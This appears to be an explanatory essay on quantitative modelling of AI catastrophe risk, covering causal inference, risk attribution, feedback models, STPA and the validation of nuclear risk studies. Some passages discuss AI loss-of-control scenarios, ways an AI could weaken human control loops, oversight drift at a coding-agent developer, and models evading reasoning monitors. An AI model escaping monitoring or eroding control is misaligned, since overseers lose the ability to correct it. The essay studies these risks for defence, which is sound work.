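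If the ministry already knows that there is no second route, learning the chance of a flaw has no value for this choice. The estimated risk could double, but protecting the safeguard would still be better. Knowing the chance of a flaw could be valuable for another decision, such as whether to ban systems with a risk above 0.009.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the term more loosely, for experiments that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. That is reasonable for measuring the risk, but a ministry that chose research this way could pay for studies that would never change its decision.

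### Seeing racing and stopping it

If all three safeguards in the example have failed, the probability that racing was intense is 0.996. If racing causes the safeguards to fail, a policy against it would prevent nearly all such failures. But the probability would be the same if racing doesn't cause them to fail, so a minister can't tell from this figure alone whether the policy would work.

Pearl's sprinkler example illustrates the difference between seeing and doing. In his notation, *P*(harm | racing is low) is the probability of harm when we observe little racing, and *P*(harm | *do*(racing is low)) is the probability when we intervene to make racing low. The two probabilities differ when something else affects both racing and the safeguards.

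Suppose that in every past case racing was intense where regulation was lax and nowhere else. The records then contain no company with lax regulation and little racing, which is the situation that a policy against racing alone would create. The result depends on how often each safeguard would fail there:

| Failure rate with lax regulation but no intense racing | What caused the failures | Risk after the policy |
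|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing alone | 0.00004 |
| 0.30 | Both | 0.0017 |
| 0.50 | Lax regulation alone | 0.0075 |

All three rows fit the same records perfectly, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The analyst would need cases in which racing and regulation varied separately, or good evidence of how each affects a company's decisions.

With enough such cases, and if regulation is the only common cause, the analyst can calculate the effect of racing with Pearl's adjustment formula, where *r* is the state of regulation:

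$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{racing})) = \sum_r P(\text{harm} \mid \text{racing}, r) \times P(r)$$

In another invented case, regulation is lax half the time, and racing is intense in 38 per cent of the lax cases but only 2 per cent of the strict ones. Under lax regulation, the chance of harm is 0.04 with intense racing and 0.01 without. Under strict regulation, the chances are 0.008 and 0.001. Companies in an intense race cause harm 8.6 times as often as others, but making racing intense would multiply the risk by only 4.4. The rest of the difference is because racing companies are usually also under lax regulation.

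Some common causes are harder to record than regulation. *Discussion*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, gives the example of a research culture that affects both progress in AI capabilities and investment in safety. The chapter suggests adding a variable for the hidden cause or, if its effects are uncertain, calculating the result under several assumptions, as in the table above.

The same caution applies to sensitivity analysis. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes a network learned from survey answers, in which views on developing AI were most sensitive to people's interest in AI. Knowing how interested someone is therefore helps predict their views, but it doesn't show that making people more interested would change their views.

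Importance measures can also go wrong in this way. If the company in the three-safeguard example cancels its outside review for reasons unrelated to racing, the risk rises to 0.0156. If an outsider learns that the review has failed, the failure is also evidence of racing, so the risk is 0.054. The review's risk achievement worth is therefore 2.1 or 7.1, depending on whether the analyst sets the failure or observes it. Rausand notes that the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure doesn't work for components with common-cause failures, although analysts sometimes still use the difference between the risk when the component fails and the risk when it works. To assess a policy, they should calculate that difference by setting the component's state, not observing it.

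### "Set racing to low" is not one action

Even a correct causal arrow from racing to the safeguards leaves a practical question, because nobody can simply set racing to low. A treaty, a merger or a market crash might all end a race, but each would do other things as well. Suppose each ends intense racing completely and has one side effect:

| How racing ends | Side effect | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
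| No particular way | None | 0.00004 |
| Merger | No independent experts remain to carry out the outside review | 0.0008 |
| Treaty | One system in 20 moves to a secret project, where each safeguard fails half the time | 0.0019 |
| Market crash | Companies cut safety staff, and each safeguard fails 30 per cent of the time | 0.0081 |

The crash ends the race and leaves the risk higher than at the start. The merger looks fairly safe, but it concentrates power in one company, which this top event doesn't cover. Rivals might respond to the treaty in ways the table leaves out.

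Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty when they ask how many deaths obesity causes. Exercise, surgery and smoking can all lower a person's weight, with very different effects on health.

The 0.00004 is still a useful estimate of racing's effect through the safeguards, and an analyst can add the side effects of a particular policy to it. But it shouldn't appear in a list of policy options. A better model would give the treaty or merger its own decision node, with arrows to racing and to everything else it changes. "Require 90 days of testing before release" is much closer to a definite action, though the analyst still has to say who enforces it and what counts as testing.

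A policy can also change an index of racing without changing the rivalry itself. For example, if analysts score racing partly by whether companies bring launches forward after a rival's announcement, a ban on announcements would lower the score while the companies continued to race in private.

### Why shares of blame can exceed 100 per cent

People often ask what share of a risk is due to racing, weak policy or poor security. A natural answer is the fraction of the risk that would disappear without that cause:

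$$\text{share}_i = \frac{Q - Q(\text{no } i)}{Q}$$

In the three-safeguard example, a flawless system would remove all of the risk, so the flaw's share is 100 per cent. A perfect test, perfect review or perfect monitoring would each do the same, so the failure of each safeguard also has a share of 100 per cent. Racing's share is 99.5 per cent. The five shares are all correct even though they add up to almost 500 per cent, because the causes work together and the same disaster counts once for every cause whose absence would have prevented it.

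The invented case of the criminal gangs shows the same effect on a smaller scale. AI raised yearly damage from $100 million to $198 million by increasing four factors, which multiply together. The first column of figures gives the share of the $98 million increase that would disappear if only that factor returned to its old value:

| Factor | Share that would disappear | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
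| Number of gangs | 34% | 27% |
| Attempts per gang | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of success | 34% | 27% |
| Damage per success | 18% | 14% |
| Total | 126% | 100% before rounding |

Shapley shares come from game theory. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each factor its average contribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this to the logarithm of the risk. Because the factors multiply, the calculation reduces to

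$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln(\text{new}_i / \text{old}_i)}{\sum_j \left|\ln(\text{new}_j / \text{old}_j)\right|}$$

A factor that has fallen gets a negative share, and the absolute values of the shares add up to 100 per cent. In the nine cyber models, none of the four factors consistently had the largest share, and attempts per attacker never did.

Shapley shares are useful for describing a change that has already happened, but not for predicting what a policy would achieve. Attempts per gang have a share of 33 per cent, yet returning them to their old level would remove 40 per cent of the increase. A second policy that then returned the number of gangs to its old level would remove another 27 per cent, though it would have removed 34 per cent on its own. A government comparing packages of policies should therefore calculate the risk under each whole package instead of adding up the reductions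 from its parts.

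## Feedback loops and harms without a single failure event

In every diagram so far, the arrows lead only from causes to harm, but effects can also feed back into their causes. A more capable AI system earns more revenue, the revenue attracts investment, and the investment pays for an even more capable system. An incident can also lead to a stricter law, which may slow a race between developers and make the next incident less likely. Trees and ordinary Bayesian networks can't include such loops directly, because the arrows would lead from a variable back to itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that this makes Bayesian networks less suitable for systems whose parts keep reacting to each other.

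Leaving out one arrow to remove a loop can change the answer a great deal. Suppose each rise in capability leads, through revenue and investment, to a further rise 60 per cent as large the next year. A 10 per cent rise is then followed by rises of 6 per cent, 3.6 per cent and so on. Ignoring compounding, these add up to 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 per cent. An analyst who dropped the arrow from investment to capability would count only the first 10 per cent.

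### One loop over three years

A dynamic Bayesian network can represent feedback without a loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each period. Suppose racing affects incidents in the same year, incidents affect the next year's law, and the law affects racing in the year it applies. Every path runs forwards in time, so none returns to its starting point.

| Variable | Parents | Probability |
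|---|---|---|
| Strict law, year 1 | none | 0 |
| Strict law, later years | last year's law and incident | If the law was weak: 0.5 after an incident, otherwise 0. If it was strict: 1 after an incident, otherwise 0.8 |
| Intense racing | this year's law | 0.2 if strict, 0.6 if weak |
| Serious incident | this year's racing | 0.3 if intense, otherwise 0.05 |

A strict law can lapse after a quiet year because legislators may decide that it was unnecessary. The network gives these results:

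| Year | Strict law | Intense racing | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 19% |
| 3 | 17% | 53% | 18% |

An incident in the first year lowers the chance of one in the second from 20 to 15 per cent. If the same rules continued for decades, the yearly chance would settle at about 16 per cent. It would fall towards 10 per cent if legislators never let the law lapse, so much of the long-run risk comes from lapses during years without an incident.

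The first year needs 5 numbers and each later year needs 8, which makes 21 for three years and 77 for ten. If the same tables apply every year, 9 numbers are enough for any period, but that assumption is a poor one for AI, where both capabilities and defences can change within months. The tables also grow quickly as dependencies on the previous year are added. If each variable could also depend on all three of the previous year's variables, each later year would need 40 numbers. With ten yes-or-no variables that each depended on all ten from the year before, each later year would need 10,240.

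Jackson and colleagues consider such models feasible but warn that they add parameters and uncertainty. The alternative is to keep a static model and replace it often, though participants in their workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. The length of a dynamic model's time step also matters, because attackers and defenders may react to each other several times during one attack, and yearly steps would miss these reactions.

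### Equations and simulated developers

System dynamics models track quantities that build up over time, such as computing power, with equations for how fast each one changes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on a classic example, Richardson's equations for an arms race. Each side's arms grow with its rival's stock, while their cost holds them back. For two identical developers with yearly spending *x* and *y*, a version of the equations is

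$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - mx + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = kx - my + g$$

Here *k* is how strongly each developer reacts to the other's spending, *m* is how strongly costs restrain its own spending, and *g* is a constant push to spend more whatever the rival does. If *k* is smaller than *m*, each developer's spending settles at *g*/(*m* − *k*). With *g* = 3 and *m* = 0.8, it settles at $10 billion when *k* is 0.5 and at $30 billion when *k* is 0.7, but keeps growing when *k* is 0.9. A small change in how rivals react can therefore make stable spending grow without limit, which a yes-or-no variable for racing would not show.

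*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the world economy, includes an investment loop. Investment buys computing power for training and running AI, AI automates work, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. The model's outputs are economic, so a risk analyst would have to add hazards and safeguards.

In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms' research creates a shared risk of disaster, and others see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. If capability doubled every six months and the delay were six months, outsiders would be reacting to systems half as capable as the best ones inside the firms. The model also assumes that a capability creates no risk before deployment, which is doubtful because developers use their newest systems internally. In the model of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024),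 the delay in discovering dangerous capabilities grows because market pressure quickly reduces investment in new safety tests.

Agent-based models simulate each developer separately and give it rules for reacting to the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which developers must complete a certain number of steps. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move faster. If the race has 30 steps and unsafe developers move at speed 1.5, they finish in 20 rounds instead of 30. In this model, the risk from unsafe development falls only on the developer that takes it. This assumption may suit a failed product but not a catastrophe that harms everyone.

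The first version of this model assumed that every developer interacts equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines whether safety choices change when some developers have more contacts than others. A simple example shows why they might. Suppose one of ten developers cuts corners, and each of the others starts doing so if at least half of the rivals it watches do. If everyone watches everyone, each careful developer sees only one of its nine rivals cutting corners, so no one else starts. If the developers form a ring and each watches only its two neighbours, the developers on either side of the reckless one see half of their rivals cutting corners, so they start too. The behaviour spreads around the ring, and after five rounds all ten are cutting corners. A model that tracks only the average developer would start at 10 per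 cent in both cases and predict the same outcome for each.

System dynamics is easier to use when totals matter most, and agent-based models are worth the extra work when it matters who reacts to whom. Both need rules of behaviour that nobody has measured well for AI developers. An analyst can still run either model thousands of times with different assumptions, count how often racing becomes intense, and enter that frequency in a Bayesian network.

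### Accidents in which every part works

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a broader criticism of fault trees and event trees, which explain an accident as a chain of events, usually failures. She argues that accidents happen because a whole system, including its managers and regulators, does not keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works as intended, as when NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because the designers had misunderstood how the components would affect the spacecraft as a whole. Adding backups doesn't solve this problem and can create new ones. In flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the two versions.

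Analysts who describe an accident as a chain of events also have a lot of freedom in choosing which cause to name. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R, the code for a different radio beacon, instead of ROZO. Leveson lists seven explanations, from a careless pilot to the lack of an international standard for navigation data. All seven fit the same events, but each suggests that a different person or organization should change.

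Leveson's main example of upstream conditions is the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the worst industrial accident in history. To save money, the plant's owners had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. On the day of the leak, a worker washing a pipe failed to insert a disk. A similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before, and Leveson argues that, given the plant's condition, something else would have set off the disaster even if the worker had inserted the disk.

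As an illustration, suppose each of 20 independent slips has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a year, and any one of them causes a disaster in a run-down plant. The chance of disaster that year is then 64 per cent. Eliminating one slip, perhaps the one that an inquiry blamed, lowers it only to 62 per cent. Restoring the plant so that a disaster requires at least two slips lowers it to 26 per cent.

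The example also shows that a probabilistic model can represent Leveson's point if the plant's condition is one of its variables. Her criticism is stronger as a warning about how analysts look for causes. An analyst who starts by listing broken parts may overlook the plant's condition or a dangerous interaction between working parts.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of searching for such causes, based on Leveson's account of accidents. The *STPA Handbook*, which she wrote with John Thomas, teaches the method. It has four steps:

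1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom and what feedback they receive.
3. For each instruction, ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
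4. Work out why each of these might happen. The answers are called loss scenarios.

In the example of the hurried company, managers might never give the instruction to withdraw the product, or might give it too late. They might also withdraw a sound product that hospitals depend on, or put a dangerous one back on sale before anyone has repaired it. A withdrawal may be late because the monitoring team's report arrives late, because the managers misunderstand it, or because they understand it but wait when a rival is about to launch. Racing is therefore one reason why somebody with the right information may give the wrong instruction.

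*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) applies these ideas to a deliberately simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI after its release. It lists ways an AI could make each part of the control loop less reliable. For example, people may depend on the AI so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off. Governments may relax rules after a period without accidents, as the legislators did in the three-year example, even if the good record was luck.

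The result is a table of prompts for other analysts. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of the prompts applied. They did not compare the table with other methods, so the trial shows that it is usable but not that it finds more. They also left out both systems with several interacting AI agents and the layers of management and regulation above the people in control.

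In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI coding agent at the typical developer they had reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers (a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent), which control the company's code. They used a language model to help produce about 250 loss scenarios. These were too specific to be useful for such a simple structure, so another copy of the model grouped them into about 30 general types. In one type, a decision procedure takes so long that the right instruction comes too late. In another, each team assumes a different team is watching for the problem.

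Thirty types are much easier to discuss than 250 scenarios, and many of the types would apply to other systems. But the grouping depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that the language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered. Other analysts would probably produce a different list from the same documents.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for danger in the ordinary variation of everyday work. One danger they identified is drift, the gradual weakening of controls. Over months, a company may grant more exceptions to its rules and drop alerts that seem useless, while its reviewers have more code to check. Each change is reasonable but weakens control. Four independent checks that each miss 5 per cent of problems together miss about 6 in a million. If each check drifts to missing 10 per cent, together they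 miss 100 in a million, 16 times as many, although no check has failed. The researchers had no access to a company's internal records, so they could not tell whether such drift is happening.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The main objection to STPA is that it finds scenarios without showing which ones matter most. Touzet and colleagues list STPA among their tools for building scenarios, and they want analysts to combine these tools with estimates of probability. Suppose a company has 30 types of loss scenario and can fix only five. Fixing five at random would remove a sixth of the risk on average. If five of the types account for 80 per cent of the risk and the company knows which five, fixing those would remove almost five times as much.

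Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their results. They say a ranking needs data on how often failures occur, which AI companies don't publish, and that guesses would look more reliable than they are. They also see little basis for a full quantitative model of loss of control, because there is no agreed list of the steps leading to it, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined an AI is to cause one.

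The two positions can be combined. Some fixes, such as naming a person who can pause an AI agent, are easy enough to make without a ranking. For the rest, a company could take the scenarios from STPA and estimate the parts it can measure, such as how long its reviewers take to respond. Outsiders can estimate much less, but they can use the scenarios to check whether a published network has left out an important cause.

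### Harm without a clear top event

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. They add a "structural" perspective, which looks at how AI changes the situations in which people compete and how competition changes what people do with AI.

One example of competition affecting AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The methods in earlier sections can represent this case, with the disabled braking as the failure and the pressure as an upstream condition.

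AI's effects on strategic conditions are harder to model than the effects of those conditions on AI. AI might help states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, which would give even a defensive government a reason to strike first in a crisis. War could then follow even if no AI system failed or was misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. An analyst can still make the war the top event and include AI among its upstream conditions.

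*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that may have no single failure event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, voting and consumer choice may continue but have less effect, even if no AI disobeys anyone. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent, since they are often less responsive to their citizens.

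The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them replace more people. Even a remedy may shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people keep their incomes but lose the influence they had as taxpayers.

A small calculation shows how much this reinforcement could matter. Suppose people lose 2 per cent of their original influence over the economy each year, and the same over the state. At that rate they lose half in 25 years and all of it in 50. Now let each loss also add to the other, so that every year influence over the economy falls by a further tenth of what people have already lost over the state, and the reverse. If *d* is the fraction lost so far, then

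$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.02 + 0.1\,d_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t = 0.2 \times (1.1^t - 1)$$

People now lose half of their influence in about 13 years and all of it in about 19. A model that treated their loss of influence over the economy and over the state as separate would overestimate the time available to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws gradual loss of control as a flowchart from more capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who can't afford to live. The flowchart is easy to follow, but it leaves out how the economic and political losses reinforce each other.

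The calculation also has no opposing loop. People who lose their jobs might vote for limits on AI, which would slow the decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a common assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to become harder as people lose economic and political power. An analyst should include both loops, and the result will depend largely on which acts faster.

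### Can an upstream condition be the catastrophe?

People who have little influence over their governments are less able to demand safety rules, so in a model of accidents, their loss of influence is an upstream condition. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become an existential catastrophe in its own right. That seems possible for any condition that is very bad in itself and very hard to reverse. A permanent loss of human influence might be such a condition, but a race between companies isn't, since it can end without lasting harm.

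A condition can't be both upstream and the top event at the same point in a model. An upstream condition has to pass the screening-off test, meaning that once the hazard and the safeguards are fixed, knowing the condition gives no further information about the harm. A condition that is itself the harm fails this test, because knowing the condition means knowing whether the harm has occurred, even with the hazard and safeguards fixed. Adding a missing variable can't fix this, because nothing lies between the condition and the harm.

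The analyst therefore has to make the condition the new top event and rearrange the rest of the diagram around it. The pressure to replace workers and the taxation of AI companies become upstream conditions. There may be no proximate hazard, because no single step need be much closer to the harm than the others. In a bow-tie, the most important safeguards would be those that slow the decline or make it reversible. If the decline reinforces itself, the analyst also needs separate variables for influence in different years, since a loss in 2030 may help cause a larger one in 2035.

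The new top event needs a threshold, and choosing it is partly a moral judgement. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose control, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew fivefold while people's share of income fell from 60 to 20 per cent, their total income would rise by two thirds. An analyst would count this as an improvement if the top event were poverty, but as a severe loss if it were a decline in people's share of income.

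If the condition also remains a cause of other disasters, the analyst must avoid counting the same future twice. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of influence and a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident, and half of the accidents happen in futures where people have also lost their influence. The chance of at least one is then 7 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent obtained by adding the two.

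## Checking a model and deciding what it may be used for

Nuclear engineers have the longest record of comparing a large risk model with later events. In the *Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team also estimated that an accident at one of these reactors was about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people, with a chance of one in a million per year.

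In 1977 the Commission appointed seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the margin of error. They found that data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had dealt poorly with common causes of failure. Other faults made the risk look too high, such as ignoring the chance that operators might improvise a way out of an accident.

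Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no tree can be mathematically complete, so analysts have to show that only small risks are missing. They weren't convinced that Rasmussen's team had shown this for fires and earthquakes. Outside experts also struggled to follow any calculation through the study, which made it hard to check.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the firm Science Applications, defended the study but agreed that it understated the uncertainty. It concluded that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high and that the error bars were 13 times too small. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes a January 1979 statement in which the Commission said that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

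Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had accumulated roughly 200 reactor-years since the study appeared, so its figure implied a 1 per cent chance of a core melt in that time, or 5 per cent at the top of its range. One early accident is weak evidence about a rate, but how it happened was more informative. A fault in the water supply shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the Commission's priorities did not reflect this. Touzet and colleagues note that the method became much more influential after the accident.

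In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three cores melted. Reactors of the two types in the study have now run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. At the study's estimated rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 melts in that time. There have been four, excluding Chernobyl, which was a different type of reactor. That is 1 in 3,750, slightly above the top of the study's range. If we count the three at Fukushima as one accident, because they had a common cause, the rate is 1 in 7,500, well within the range. With only two accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 2,400, so after half a century we still can't tell from the record whether the study's estimate was right.

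### Checking a model without outcomes

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check a model against. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, and that the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve this problem, but they discussed several partial checks.

One way to check a model is to test parts of it. Suppose a cyber model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 20 to 30 per cent. Researchers could recruit 200 novices and give a randomly chosen half of them access to an AI model. If 35 of the 100 novices with AI succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 without it, the estimated increase is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 27 points. That result is consistent with the assumed increase of 10 points,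 but also with an increase of 20.

A model can be wrong even if each of its parts is correct. In the example with three safeguards, testing each one separately would give its correct failure rate but wouldn't show that racing makes them fail together, so analysts also need data on how often they fail at the same time.

The workshop came close to a consensus that the field needs several models instead of one. Different questions may need different models, and comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, and no model of AI catastrophe has a track record.

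Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share a mistake. Suppose three teams work separately to model the three safeguards. The first team estimates that each safeguard fails 13 per cent of the time, the second 14 per cent and the third 15 per cent. If all the teams assume the safeguards fail independently, they get 0.0022, 0.0027 and 0.0034 for the chance that all three fail. These estimates are close to each other but far below the true 0.025.

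Participants also suggested checking whether a model's variables rank in the same order when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order shows that the model is coherent, but not that it is correct. Participants disagreed about how much detail a model needs. This may depend on the model's purpose, since a regulator setting a threshold in advance needs a simpler and more repeatable model than a researcher exploring possible causes.

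A more routine precaution is for modellers to log every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Most participants wanted to update the model when new evidence appeared, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. Someone can then use the log to find which probabilities to revise without rebuilding the whole model.

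### Five checks and their signs of failure

Someone who has to judge a finished model can begin with these checks, most of which take days, not months:

| Weakness | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing routes | Compare the diagram with real incidents and with scenarios from a separate search, such as STPA | An incident or scenario has no path through the diagram |
| Hidden independence | Assume that one safeguard has failed and recalculate | The chance that the others fail stays the same, although they share deadlines, staff or data |
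| Uncertain structure | Recalculate with each gate or arrow that a serious critic defends | The result moves outside the range that the modellers gave |
| Unstable rankings | Compare the possible measures again under other plausible inputs and structures | A different measure comes out best |
| Undefined states | Ask two people to score the same cases, for instance as "intense racing" or not | They agree little more often than they would by chance |

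A model that fails a check may still be useful. Barrett and Baum labelled two gates in their fault tree "AND/OR?", so it fails the structure check, but it clearly shows what people need to find out.

Missing routes are the hardest weakness to detect, because a reviewer may overlook the same ones as the modeller. A method that ecologists use to count fish can roughly estimate how many are missing. Suppose two teams search for routes to harm independently. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to think of the same dangers. It also doesn't measure how likely the routes are.

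Reviewers should also look closely at how a model treats human error. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised later reactor risk assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that the people who approve something always read it first.

### What laws and company policies ask for

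The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a risk model. Signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to systemic risk modeling under Measure 3.3. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. A developer could therefore submit a Bayesian network or a few written scenarios, and a regulator would have no settled standard for rejecting either.

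Jackson and colleagues write that California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish risk assessments and plans for reducing the risk. The law defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but it largely lets developers choose how to assess the risk.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's response to both sets of rules. OpenAI says it models systemic risk and estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. But its decisions depend mainly on tiers of model capability. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for loss of control if it can reliably escape detection even when people monitor its written reasoning. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed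 it, which is a sensible precaution. OpenAI also considers how well its safeguards work and how likely harm is, but it states no maximum acceptable probability of harm.

Capability tiers are easier to test than probabilities, and other developers also use them. But a tier stays the same whether a company tests a system for three months or three weeks. Racing, weak policy and poor security can affect a decision based on tiers only through the judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough.

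At least one developer has a safety policy that it may adjust in response to its rivals' conduct. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework announced in April 2025 includes a clause, quoted by Fortune (2025), that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The Decoder reports that any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

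A capability test can't show whether that condition holds. Suppose a rival's careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack this year, and OpenAI's own system would create another 10 per cent chance with weaker safeguards. If different attackers would use the two systems, the chance of at least one attack rises to 19 per cent. If the same attackers would choose between them, it might stay at 10 per cent. OpenAI would need a risk model to tell these cases apart, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anyone modeling several developers should also draw an arrow from each rival's safeguards to OpenAI's. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

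On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

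An outside auditor could ask for a company's risk model and run the five checks on it. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Jackson and colleagues warn that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it, and they suggest research into assigning evaluators at random.

### Firm guarantees and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues doubt that probabilities are enough for the worst outcomes. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger. An airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks must survive a fixed scenario of a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest. It certifies a submarine only on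 verifiable facts, such as measurements and test results, and does not accept probabilities as evidence. Engineers use probabilities mainly for new equipment without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs the same combination, and that the probability of some catastrophes must be zero. They admit that nobody can guarantee this today. Developers train AI models instead of designing each part, so they can't predict behaviour from a blueprint. A general-purpose system can fail in too many ways to list, it may find a way around a rule, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore want urgent research into AI systems whose safety people can prove.

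"Zero" is too strong a claim, even in the industries they describe. The rule about engine failure makes one kind of crash very unlikely, but aircraft still crash for other reasons. A guarantee covers only the scenarios it lists, and only while its assumptions hold.

The three-safeguard example shows why a regulator might want both approaches. The company passes a fixed rule that no two failures may be enough to cause harm, because harm requires all three safeguards to fail. Yet about one system in 130 causes harm, because racing can make all three fail. A probabilistic model can include this common cause, which the rule leaves out. The rule's advantage is that a company can't get around it by adjusting a probability that nobody can check. A regulator could also set some fixed requirements without understanding how an AI model works, such as making a company demonstrate that it can shut down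 every copy it runs within an hour.

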